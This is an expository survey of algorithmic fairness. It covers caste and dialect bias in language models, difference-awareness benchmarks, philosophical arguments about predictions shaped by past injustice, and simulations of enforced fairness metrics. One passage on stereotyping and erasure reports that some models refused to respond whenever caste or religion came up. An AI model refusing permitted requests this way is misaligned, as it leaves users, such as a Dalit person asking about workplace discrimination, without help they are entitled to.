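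In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) had five families of models rate potential marriage partners from 1 to 10, using real matrimonial profiles in which only caste and income were changed. Matches within a caste received ratings up to about 30 percent higher than matches between castes, and Dalit candidates received an additional penalty. Caste affected ratings far more than income did. In the estimates for GPT-5-nano, a Brahmin man's average rating of a woman fell by 2.45 points if she was Dalit instead of Brahmin, while moving her from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered her rating by only about 0.4 points.

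A metric can miss this pattern even with caste on the list. These are GPT-5-nano's estimated ratings of women, averaged over social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability:

| Man's caste | Brahmin woman | Dalit woman |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 9.27 | 6.82 |
| Kshatriya | 7.52 | 7.04 |
| Vaishya | 7.60 | 7.11 |
| Shudra | 6.98 | 7.36 |
| Dalit | 6.19 | 9.16 |
| Average | 7.51 | 7.50 |

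Brahmin and Dalit women have almost the same average rating, so an auditor who compared only averages would find parity. But the ratings would steer almost everyone towards their own caste, and marriage within castes is how the caste system has lasted. An auditor could find this by comparing the ratings separately for men of each caste, but would first need to know to look for marriage within castes.

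The prompt asked for ratings from the point of view of someone from a traditional family. A model could give low ratings to marriages between castes because it correctly predicts what such a family would think. These ratings might be useful in a study of Indian marriage, but a matchmaking service that used them would help enforce the families' preferences.

### Dialect and other indirect cues

Language models can treat groups differently even when the text doesn't name a group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4, the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted these speakers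 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for speakers of standard English. They chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent for speakers of standard English.

The same models gave much more positive answers when the researchers asked them about Black people directly. Training with human feedback had improved what the models said openly about race but left in place a prejudice about dialect that an audit would have missed if it only swapped the words "Black" and "white".

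A group metric computed by race might detect some of the effect but understate its size. If 30 percent of Black applicants write in the dialect and this lowers their selection rate by 10 points, the gap between Black and white applicants is only 3 points, because the average for Black applicants includes those who write in standard English.

Vedula and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer models when they tested cultural practices instead of dialect. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a loaded question about a person described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but gave the stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day. Across the eight open-weight models, the average bias score rose from 0.05 for questions that named the group to 0.31 for questions that only implied it.

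The three closed models did better in that their guesses were not consistently stereotyped, although hints made them guess more often when they should have said the answer was unknown. GPT-5-mini scored 0.12 when the group was named and 0.09 when it was hinted at. These results show that indirect cues are still a problem for some models from 2025 and 2026. Finding out whether those models are prejudiced against dialects would need a separate test.

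Better measurement can close much of this gap, because researchers can vary a cue as easily as a name. But they first have to think of the cue, and people have to agree on what it indicates. Vedula and colleagues also collected cues for race, but dropped them all because the people checking them disagreed too much.

### Stereotyping and erasure

A model that describes Dalits as dirty harms them even if it is not used to make decisions about them. Researchers call this representational harm, to distinguish it from the unfair allocation of jobs, loans or other goods. It includes stereotyping and erasure, which means leaving a group out or failing to recognise what is distinctive about it. Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration cannot be calculated in such cases, because their formulas require a decision or a score for each person.

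Stereotyping is easier to measure than erasure. Tests such as *AmchiBias* and *ImplicitBBQ* count how often a model prefers a stereotype, but they can only find the stereotypes they include. Erasure can improve a bias score. *IndiCASA* reports that Google's Gemma models often refused to respond when a prompt mentioned caste or religion. A model that refuses produces no stereotypes, but it also can't help a Dalit user who asks about discrimination at work.

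Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to measure a related kind of harm. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. For example, listeners may believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice, or people may lack the concepts to make sense of what has happened to them. Quaresmini and colleagues represent each such injustice as a shortfall,

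Δ = |I* − I|

where I* is the ideal level of something, such as a speaker's credibility, and I is the actual level. They then apply indices that economists use for inequality of income, including the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Suppose a professional network shows posts by ten members of group A and ten of group B, and each group receives 100 views. Every member of group A gets 10 views, while one member of group B gets 91 and the other nine get 1 each. The average is the same in both groups, but the Gini index is 0 in group A and 0.81 in group B. The index shows that nearly everyone in group B gets very little attention, which comparing the averages would miss. Quaresmini and colleagues also recommend tracking such indices over time, because posts that get attention now tend to get more later.

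The indices measure attention well enough, but credibility is harder to measure. Someone has to decide how credible each speaker ought to be, and if the only evidence is other users' ratings, that standard may itself reflect prejudice. The formula also gives the same result for a speaker who receives too much credibility as for one who receives too little. Quaresmini and colleagues leave modelling excess credibility to future work and accept that their indices cover only the part of epistemic injustice that can be treated as a distribution. Better measurement can close some of this gap, but measuring how much belief a speaker receives doesn't fully capture the insult of being disbelieved.

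### When equal treatment is the error

Treating groups alike can also be a mistake, as when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions, the right answer depends on a difference between groups. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although employers usually can't select by religion. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. Four of the benchmarks test facts, such as American law, and four test value judgements, such as which of two assumptions would do more harm.

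Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly favours a group in the second half. A model that always says there is no difference scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that gets every question in the first half right but favours a group in every question in the second half scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

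Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness, even on matters of fact. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answer that they weren't when told to be fair.

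Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four tests of value judgements with newer models. They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. To correct this, they make a model decide whether group membership matters before it answers the question. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

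However, the two-step method also made some models report differences where there were none. In one test, models judge whether Black Americans, white Americans or neither group needs extra help to enter a given occupation. With the method, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on this test rose from 76.8 to 89.7 percent, but its overall accuracy fell from 60.4 to 51.9 percent. On the questions where neither group needed help, its accuracy fell from 44 to 14 percent. Prompts that told it to reconsider its answer, some of which warned against bias, instead reduced its difference awareness to 24.8 percent on average.

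Training may work better than prompting. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether a question requires recognising a group difference, and raised its accuracy from 39.0 to 68.8 percent. Before training, it answered yes to 88.6 percent of the questions, though yes was correct for only about half. So a model may answer that group differences matter when asked in general terms, but choose answers to specific questions that don't reflect them.

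The training also made some of the model's explanations more harmful, even as its judgements improved. In one illustration, a model correctly judges that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but its explanation is that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A test that checked only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this problem. Pan and colleagues removed 72.6 percent of such cases by finding them and retraining the model on safer explanations.

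Better benchmarks can show whether a model recognises the right differences on questions of law or fact, but people disagree about the right answers to questions of value. The occupation test, for example, marks a model as correct if it favours more effort to recruit Black Americans wherever they are underrepresented, and many people who understand the statistics would reject that answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose benchmarks that match their own values. A low score on the occupation test could mean that a model overlooks a history of exclusion, or that it takes that history into account but does not favour more recruitment effort.

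## Accurate predictions of unjust conditions

People who agree that past exclusion caused a gap between two groups can still disagree about whether a decision based on that gap is unfair. Inaccurate records obscure this disagreement, because almost everyone objects to a tool that overstates a group's risk. The disagreement is easier to see when the records are accurate and members of one group do reoffend more often or repay fewer loans because of how governments, schools and employers have treated them.

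The strongest case for calling such a decision fair has four premises:

1. Decision-makers should treat people who pose the same risk equally.
2. Applying a single cut-off to an accurate score does this.
3. Somebody else committed the injustice that raised some people's risk.
4. The remedy for that injustice belongs to other policies, such as those on schools, housing or tax.

If these are true, unequal results are a reason to change society but not the decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends using a single cut-off for all groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden, defends seeking the remedy outside the decision.

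### A single cut-off

Suppose a court has to decide whether to jail a defendant until trial. Let r be the chance that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released, c the cost of detention, and b the benefit of preventing such a crime. Detention does at least as much good as harm if r × b ≥ c, so the court should detain people when

r ≥ c/b

If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the cost of detaining someone, the cut-off is 25 percent for everyone.

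In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. Research by Fogliato and colleagues gives reason to doubt such figures, but suppose they are accurate. A cut-off of 25 percent then produces a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, because more of them have risks above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to use cut-offs of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (Their text reverses the two figures, but their argument works only in this order.) The court would jail a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk. Since most violent offenders know their victims, the extra crimes would mostly harm other Black people.

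The court could also equalise the rates by making its predictions worse. If it pooled high-risk and low-risk Black defendants and assigned each of them the pool's average risk, fewer would be above the cut-off. But the rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guesswork. Which Black defendants were jailed would then depend largely on chance rather than on how dangerous they were.

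Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination contributed to the difference in reoffending. They still think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying that difference.

In this argument, accuracy must mean more than calibration. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, a bank that scores people only by postcode has calibrated scores, but it rejects creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. An accurate prediction must therefore be the best estimate that the available information allows, which may mean using a protected characteristic. In Broward County, women who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk.

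A decision can also harm some people more than others. If detention does 1.3 times as much harm to a family without savings as it does to others, the formula raises the cut-off for that family from 25 to 32.5 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for such differences, and for easier lending standards that would improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Their approach can therefore take account of much past injustice, which is often the reason the harm differs.

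In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues put more emphasis on consequences. They contrast diabetes screening, where people mostly agree about what a good policy would achieve, with college admissions, where people disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. A college that treats equally promising applicants equally is choosing one possible policy, and has to defend it against the others.

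### People, coins and rooms

Hedden looked for an algorithm that is obviously fair but fails the group metrics. In his example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. The coins are biased, and a label on each gives its chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses this number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. These are the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

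| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Correct predictions among those who get heads | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions among those who get tails | 30% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated, but the predictions fail both demographic parity and equalised odds. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair, and no other algorithm could be expected to do better. Different base rates can't be the cause, because both rooms have a base rate of 50 percent. Hedden tested 11 statistical criteria in this way and concluded that only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

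Hedden then replaces the coins with real traits and behaviour, such as people's finances and whether they repay a loan, and supposes that an unfair process gave people those traits. If people still go to rooms at random, a calibrated algorithm can fail the same metrics without treating anyone unfairly because of their room, even though the process that produced their traits was unfair.

The coin example supports Hedden's narrow conclusion that failing a metric doesn't prove an algorithm unfair. It gives weaker support to the four-premise argument, because people were assigned to rooms at random and their room had no effect on their coin. History is relevant to race because race affected where American families could live and how much wealth they could build. Hedden acknowledges this difference between race and room membership.

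One group of critics argues, in a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the coin example does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that the metrics Hedden rejects might be necessary for some of them. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration, the one criterion Hedden keeps. It argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and have no good reason to judge algorithms differently. If so, adjusting an algorithm to counteract unequal false positive rates could be legitimate.

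### Hellman's duty not to compound injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that everyone has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, even if somebody else committed it. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by taking it or its immediate effects as a reason for a decision, and thereby adding to the victim's harm or entrenching it.

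In one of Hellman's examples, Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, wants life insurance. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so an accurate premium would be higher than average, and Amy would suffer financially as well as physically. In another, an employer rejects Aliyah, who lacks the necessary skills because the state unjustly underfunded her school. The employer rejects her for the missing skills, not for the school she attended. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because it chose which skills to look for and how much weight to give them.

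Other reasons can outweigh this one. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner is abusive because of having been abused. Hellman thinks that insurers should charge Amy the average rate, but that a law may be necessary because an insurer that did so alone might lose customers to its competitors. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states prohibited at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. She expects that in hiring and lending, the duty may help only people who fall just short of the standard.

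Hellman stresses in the version published in 2023 that better data don't solve the problem. Aliyah does lack the skills, and a more accurate test would only confirm it.

One objection is that almost every decision would violate this duty. In Hellman's own example, Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender that wants to avoid using his income might look at his credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination may have affected all of these, as well as his education, his occupation and how regularly he pays his rent. Mayson (2019) argues more generally in *Bias In, Bias Out* that in a racially stratified society, any method of prediction projects past inequality into the future, whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction.

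Hellman can reply that the duty provides a reason rather than a ban, and that the reason is weaker when injustice is less likely to have caused the trait. This avoids the absurd result that nobody may ever reject a victim of injustice. It also gives the lender a reason to search for equally good predictors that exclude fewer people from disadvantaged groups. But if injustice has affected every good predictor to a similar degree, the lender still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the duty doesn't provide a way to calculate that.

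### Personal wrongs and social patterns

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that decision-makers wrong people merely by counting traits against them that resulted from an earlier wrong. He imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and a prisoner who does badly on it because he was abused as a child. The test measures a tendency to violence, which would be relevant even in a world without child abuse. If the state instead counted the abuse itself against him, it might seem to accept the abuse as just another fact about him. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

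Eidelson quotes Hellman's reply that compounding injustice is still wrong in such cases, and that this "may be simply a point" at which their intuitions differ. Neither has a decisive argument, because they start from different judgements about examples.

Eidelson argues, on different grounds, that selecting the people who will perform best perpetuates inequality that follows race or sex, even if the decision-maker predicts everyone's performance perfectly. This inequality does damage that other inequality doesn't. It discourages people who expect discrimination from acquiring skills, and segregation concentrates its effects in particular families and neighbourhoods.

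This objection doesn't depend on who caused the pattern, and it applies to some practices that don't compound injustice, such as an unnecessary height requirement that excludes women. It also doesn't imply that an employer wrongs the applicants it rejects, so Eidelson could accept that the decision is fair to each applicant and still want the employer to choose differently. The objection does challenge the idea that remedies should be left to other policies, because accurate selection by employers and lenders is part of what those policies would have to overcome.

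### Performance for disadvantaged groups

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that predictions have their own standard of justice, separate from the standards for decisions based on them. They reject two common views: the maximalist view that people should build just societies and forget about abstract standards for algorithms, and the minimalist view that engineers should look only at how well a model performs and leave the social costs to policymakers. The MINT Lab, their research group, explains that a model that performs worse for a disadvantaged group can deserve moral criticism regardless of the effects.

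Under their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a hospital's model finds 90 percent of the ill patients in an advantaged group and 70 percent in a disadvantaged one. If better data would change these figures to 89 and 80 percent, the hospital should presumably collect the data. A gap is worse if the disadvantaged group suffers deeper injustice, or if injustice caused the gap. In a more unjust society, the hospital might therefore have to accept a larger loss for the advantaged group.

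How Lazar and Stone's principle applies to accurate predictions depends on how performance is measured. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending in Broward County, this was 76 percent for Black defendants and 75 percent for white defendants, so by this measure there was no disadvantage to correct. But the same model had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Someone who measures performance by false positives will find an injustice that someone who measures it by ranking will miss, so applying the principle still requires choosing a metric.

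### Two policing systems

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imaginary systems for deploying police. One uses records of past crime to predict where crime will happen, and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, this second system searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and sends officers to the scene or the surrounding area.

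Both systems send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where past injustice has helped concentrate violent crime. Innocent residents of these neighbourhoods therefore face more stops, searches and mistaken arrests. Yet the system based on past crime seems less fair. Loi and colleagues think it would still seem less fair if the police required stronger evidence before acting on crime history, so that both systems had the same false positive rates.

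The four-premise argument doesn't explain this difference, because both systems respond to where crime really happens. Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't explain it either if the systems perform equally well in the same society. Loi and colleagues argue that Hellman's duty also counts equally against both, since each adds the harms of policing to those of segregation and poverty. Hellman could still prefer the cameras, because a victim who needs help now is a stronger reason to send officers than a forecast is, and could more easily outweigh the reason against compounding injustice.

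Loi and colleagues propose that the important difference is in the evidence. Their counterfactual independence test has four steps:

1. Work out why the evidence predicts the outcome.
2. Check whether injustice is part of the explanation.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without that injustice.
4. Consider whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

Crime history predicts crime partly because redlining and segregation led to disinvestment, poor schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty. Without that discrimination, crime would probably be spread more evenly, and the locations of past crimes would be less useful for predicting new ones. Crime history therefore fails the test of whether evidence would be equally informative in a just society. Camera footage passes, because a camera would record an assault just as well there.

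Some evidence used for prediction passes the test. Records of thefts at a busy railway station do, because crowds attract pickpockets in any society, and so does a series of burglaries on one block over several nights. Risk scores such as COMPAS do badly on the test if they rely on prior arrests, address or employment, but a score based on threats that the defendant made during the crime could pass. The police or a court may still use evidence that fails the test, but they should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict people.

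### Predictions that help people

Loi and colleagues also apply the test to a hospital that has to ration a drug. Suppose three patients are all less likely to benefit from it:

- One has a genetic variant that interferes with the drug. This evidence passes, because the variant would have the same effect in a just society.
- One has type 2 diabetes, which makes the drug less effective. Injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities, but the evidence passes because the biological effect would remain.
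- One has unstable housing, and so may miss appointments or have nowhere to store the drug. This evidence fails, because in a fairer society with equal access to care, poor housing would not make the treatment less effective.

The hospital can provide transport or a case manager for the patient with unstable housing, and the drug may then work as well for that patient as it does for others. Such help would not make the drug work better for the patient with diabetes. Giving that patient the drug anyway would not address the injustice that contributed to the illness.

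Failing the test has the opposite significance when the purpose is to help. If injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in a minority community, Loi and colleagues see this as an additional reason to use the prediction to offer preventive care. The table compares how the different views apply to this case and to the policing systems:

| View | Patrols based on crime history | Patrols based on cameras | Preventive care based on diabetes risk |
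|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equal risk | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Hellman | Reason against | Reason against, perhaps more easily outweighed | No objection, since care reduces the harm |
| Lazar and Stone | Depends on performance for each group | Depends on performance for each group | Objection if the model could easily find more of the disadvantaged patients at risk |
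| Loi and colleagues | Caution | No objection | Extra reason in favour |

Punishing and helping can be hard to tell apart. Loi and colleagues suggest that city officials could respond to crime data with better street lighting or community mediation, but they admit that residents may also benefit from police officers who act as good neighbours. The same patrol could therefore count as protection for one resident and surveillance for another, and the test would justify sending it in the first case but not in the second.

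### Imagining a world without the injustice

The test also requires knowledge of a world nobody has observed. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. Eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be able to describe suspects in a just society, while postcodes would probably no longer predict who repays a loan. They also think the test avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to causal models of race, because anyone applying it imagines removing an unjust practice and does not have to imagine changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed.

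Cases where injustice explains only part of a prediction are harder. Suppose a neighbourhood with a bad record has a 10 percent chance of a violent crime next week, compared with 2 percent elsewhere, and that without redlining the figures would be 3 and 2 percent. The evidence seems to pass the four steps, because the record would still predict crime without redlining. But Loi and colleagues also write that crime history fails because its value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, as it does here. It would make more sense to treat the test as a matter of degree. Seven of the eight percentage points between the neighbourhood and elsewhere depend on injustice, so the police should be almost as cautious as if all eight did.

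A more serious limit is that the test applies only to the evidence, not to how people came to be as they are. Aliyah's lack of skills would predict poor performance in any society, so an employer could reject her without failing the test. The certificates in the earlier example of unequal training would pass for the same reason, as would Eidelson's personality test. Eidelson drew a similar distinction in 2021, arguing that a criterion doesn't exploit an injustice if it would be equally useful without that injustice. He took this as a reason to doubt that rejecting such people compounds an injustice. Someone who thinks the employer has a reason to make allowances for Aliyah needs to appeal to Hellman's duty or Eidelson's concern about patterns.

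### Who should provide the remedy

Making allowances can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose a bank relaxes its standards and makes 100 more loans to Black applicants, each with a 75 percent chance of repaying. About 75 of them keep their homes, but about 25 default and may end up bankrupt. Eidelson accepts that, on his own view, the stricter standard would be better if the losses outweighed the gains, even though it produces a larger racial gap. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, argue that demographic parity should be enforced only if unjust circumstances caused the differences between the groups and enforcing it would at least not harm the disadvantaged group. They cite a medical case in which enforcing parity could harm that group.

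This is a strong objection to ignoring risk, but a decision-maker can often keep an accurate prediction and change the response to it. The hospital that offers transport does this, as does a court that uses the same risk scores for everyone but requires a higher score for detention where detention does more damage.

Hedden compares the problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but take a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate algorithm unchanged and address inequality through reparations or criminal justice reform.

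However, Hedden acknowledges that the better policy may not be available. Reparations may be politically impossible, and a company that sells risk scores to police departments can't reform the tax system or control how the police use the scores. He thinks that in at least some of these cases there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair. The argument for addressing injustice through other policies instead of the algorithm is therefore much weaker when no one will adopt those policies.

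## What happened when fairness metrics were enforced

An organisation that can't reform schools or taxes can still change its own algorithm, usually by making it meet a fairness metric. But a fairness metric measures decisions, and a disadvantaged group is also affected by their consequences, such as whether borrowers repay or trainees find work. Most research on these consequences uses mathematical models or simulations on past records. Amsterdam, however, tested a system on real welfare applications.

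### Loans that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how a bank's lending changes its customers' credit scores one step later. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them, so a borrower's expected change is

chance of repaying × points gained − chance of defaulting × points lost

People who don't get a loan keep their score. The change in a group's average score is the sum of its members' score changes divided by the size of the group.

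Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting removes 100. The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. These are the customers:

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average score change per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 20% | +35 | +0.5 |
| 75% | 0% | 20% | +12.5 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | −40 | −2 |

With no fairness constraint, the bank lends only to people with a 90 percent chance of repaying, who make up 70 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Group B's average score rises by 7 points.

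Demographic parity makes the bank lend to the same share of people in both groups, and the most profitable share depends on how large the groups are. If they are the same size, that share is 40 percent. The bank then also lends to the people in group B with a 75 percent chance of repaying, and group B's average rises by 9.5 points instead of 7. Some good borrowers in group A lose their loans.

If group A is nine times as large as group B, turning away group A's good borrowers would lose the bank too much money, so it lends to 70 percent of each group. Half of the group B members who have a 40 percent chance of repaying now get loans. Most of these borrowers default, and the group's average falls by 2.5 points. The same constraint therefore helps group B in one town and harms it in another, even though its members are equally creditworthy in both.

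Equal opportunity does even worse in the second town. The bank has to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group, so it lends to 77 percent of group B, and the average falls by 5.4 points. Liu and colleagues found that either metric can be more harmful than the other. Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, if there is a lot of inequality within the group.

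They also proved that a bank under no fairness constraint never lowers a group's average credit score, provided that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a better score. This condition is usually plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest.

These results assume that the bank correctly estimates people's chances of repaying. Suppose it underestimates group B, and the people it puts at 75 and 40 percent actually have chances of 90 and 70 percent. Lending to 70 percent of the group would then raise the group's average by 15.5 points, compared with 7 if the bank followed its own estimates. Liu and colleagues showed more generally that fairness constraints are more likely to help when an institution underrates the disadvantaged group. Whether a constraint helps may therefore depend on whether the gap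 in scores is a mistake, as Blum and Stangl's results on biased labels also suggest.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40 percent of group B and leave its lending to group A unchanged. This gives the 9.5-point gain in either town and costs the bank 50 units of profit for every 1,000 people in group B. But the bank has to be able to predict how its loans will affect people, which is harder than counting the loans.

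The model covers a single round of lending and leaves out the harm of being refused a loan. A credit score is also only part of a borrower's welfare. Liu and colleagues applied the model to American credit scores from 2003, and the results matched the theory, but they had to assume how scores respond to repayment and default. Their work shows the conditions under which a fairness constraint can do harm, but not how often it does.

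### Feedback over time

Decisions also produce the data for later decisions. Liu and colleagues cite work by Danielle Ensign and others on predictive policing, where heavier patrols in a neighbourhood increase the number of crimes the police record there. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the first starts with 11 recorded crimes and the second with 10. Each day a single patrol goes to the neighbourhood with more recorded crimes and records five more. After ten days, the first neighbourhood has 61 recorded crimes and the second still has 10.

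If the patrol alternates between the neighbourhoods instead, the records after ten days show 36 and 35. Equal patrols are a kind of demographic parity, and here they stop a small difference from growing. They work because the actual level of crime is the same in both neighbourhoods.

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen used a model, which Liu and colleagues describe, to prove that imposing demographic parity in a temporary labour market can lead to an equitable long-run result in the permanent one.

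A score can also stop meeting a fairness metric because an intervention works. Suppose an employment office uses a calibrated score, so that men and women who score 0.6 both have a 60 percent risk of long-term unemployment. The office sends all of them on a course, which lowers the women's risk to 40 percent and the men's to 50. Everyone is better off, but the score is no longer calibrated because 0.6 now corresponds to a different risk for each sex. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) cites a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a score which meets calibration or equalised odds on its training data will violate the same condition once people act on it.

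Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend forecasting how a policy would change the inequality that people care about. They made such a forecast for the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men in Switzerland.

### Job training in Switzerland

Several countries use risk scores to decide which unemployed people get help first. Zezulka and Genin simulated such a system using Swiss records from 2003. They trained their models on half of a sample of 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons and ran the simulation on the other half. The best training programmes reduced the risk of staying unemployed for a year by about 11 percentage points on average but had few places.

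The simulation put people in order of predicted risk, highest first, and gave each one the most effective programme that still had room. It compared ordinary risk scores with scores that approximately met demographic parity or equal opportunity. These are the rates of long-term unemployment:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
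| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Both constraints left a larger gap than the ordinary scores did. Women's actual risk was higher, so the ordinary scores put more of them near the front of the queue. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, so roughly equal numbers of women and men got places near the front. Both sexes then improved by about the same amount, which left the gap between them in place.

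This happened without any programming error, because the metric treated a higher score as something to protect women from, while the policy prioritized people with high scores for help. If an office withheld training from people with high scores, lowering women's scores might help women. Austria had planned something similar, concentrating support on people in the middle of the risk range because it expected training to do little for those with the worst prospects. When Zezulka and Genin simulated that plan with ordinary scores, overall long-term unemployment was 38.6 percent, the same as when the highest-risk people went first, and the gender gap was slightly larger.

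The choice of programme affected long-term unemployment more than the fairness constraint did. Giving people the programme that suited them best, instead of a random one, cut the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing number of places. Enforcing equal opportunity changed the rate for each sex by half a point or less.

These outcomes are simulated and depend on strong assumptions. The Swiss records must include everything that affected both who got a programme and who found work. The courses must also work as well with five times as many places, which they wouldn't if trainees mainly took jobs that other unemployed people would have got. Zezulka and Genin conclude that an agency should forecast the effects of fairness constraints before using them, not that the constraints always make things worse.

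### Early warnings at an Ontario college

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will struggle, so that advisers can contact them early. The contract usually prevents the college from inspecting or retraining the model, so the college can only adjust unfair predictions afterwards. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods for doing this. Using 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, they built a replica of the kind of model the college had bought and evaluated the adjustments on 42,138 students kept out of the training data.

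In their study, a "positive" prediction means that the student will succeed, so the usual names for errors can be confusing:

| | Predicted to succeed | Predicted to struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the programme in time | True positive: the student is left alone | False negative: an adviser spends time on someone who was managing |
| Doesn't complete it in time | False positive: no adviser makes contact | True negative: the student gets an offer of help |

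A false positive is therefore the kind of student the system exists to find, and has missed.

Before any adjustment, the replica predicted success for 92 percent of international students and 76 percent of domestic students. It also missed 56 percent of the international students who went on to struggle, compared with 44 percent of the domestic students who did.

Two of the adjustments widened the gap in predicted success. Each was supposed to change predictions in favour of a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' versions took that to be the smallest group. International students were the smaller group, so they received the correction although their predictions were already more favourable:

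| | Predicted to succeed: international | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 91.6% | 75.6% | 56.3% |
| Reject Option | 92.1% | 71.3% | 58.2% |
| Bias Mitigation | 95.6% | 75.6% | 77.3% |

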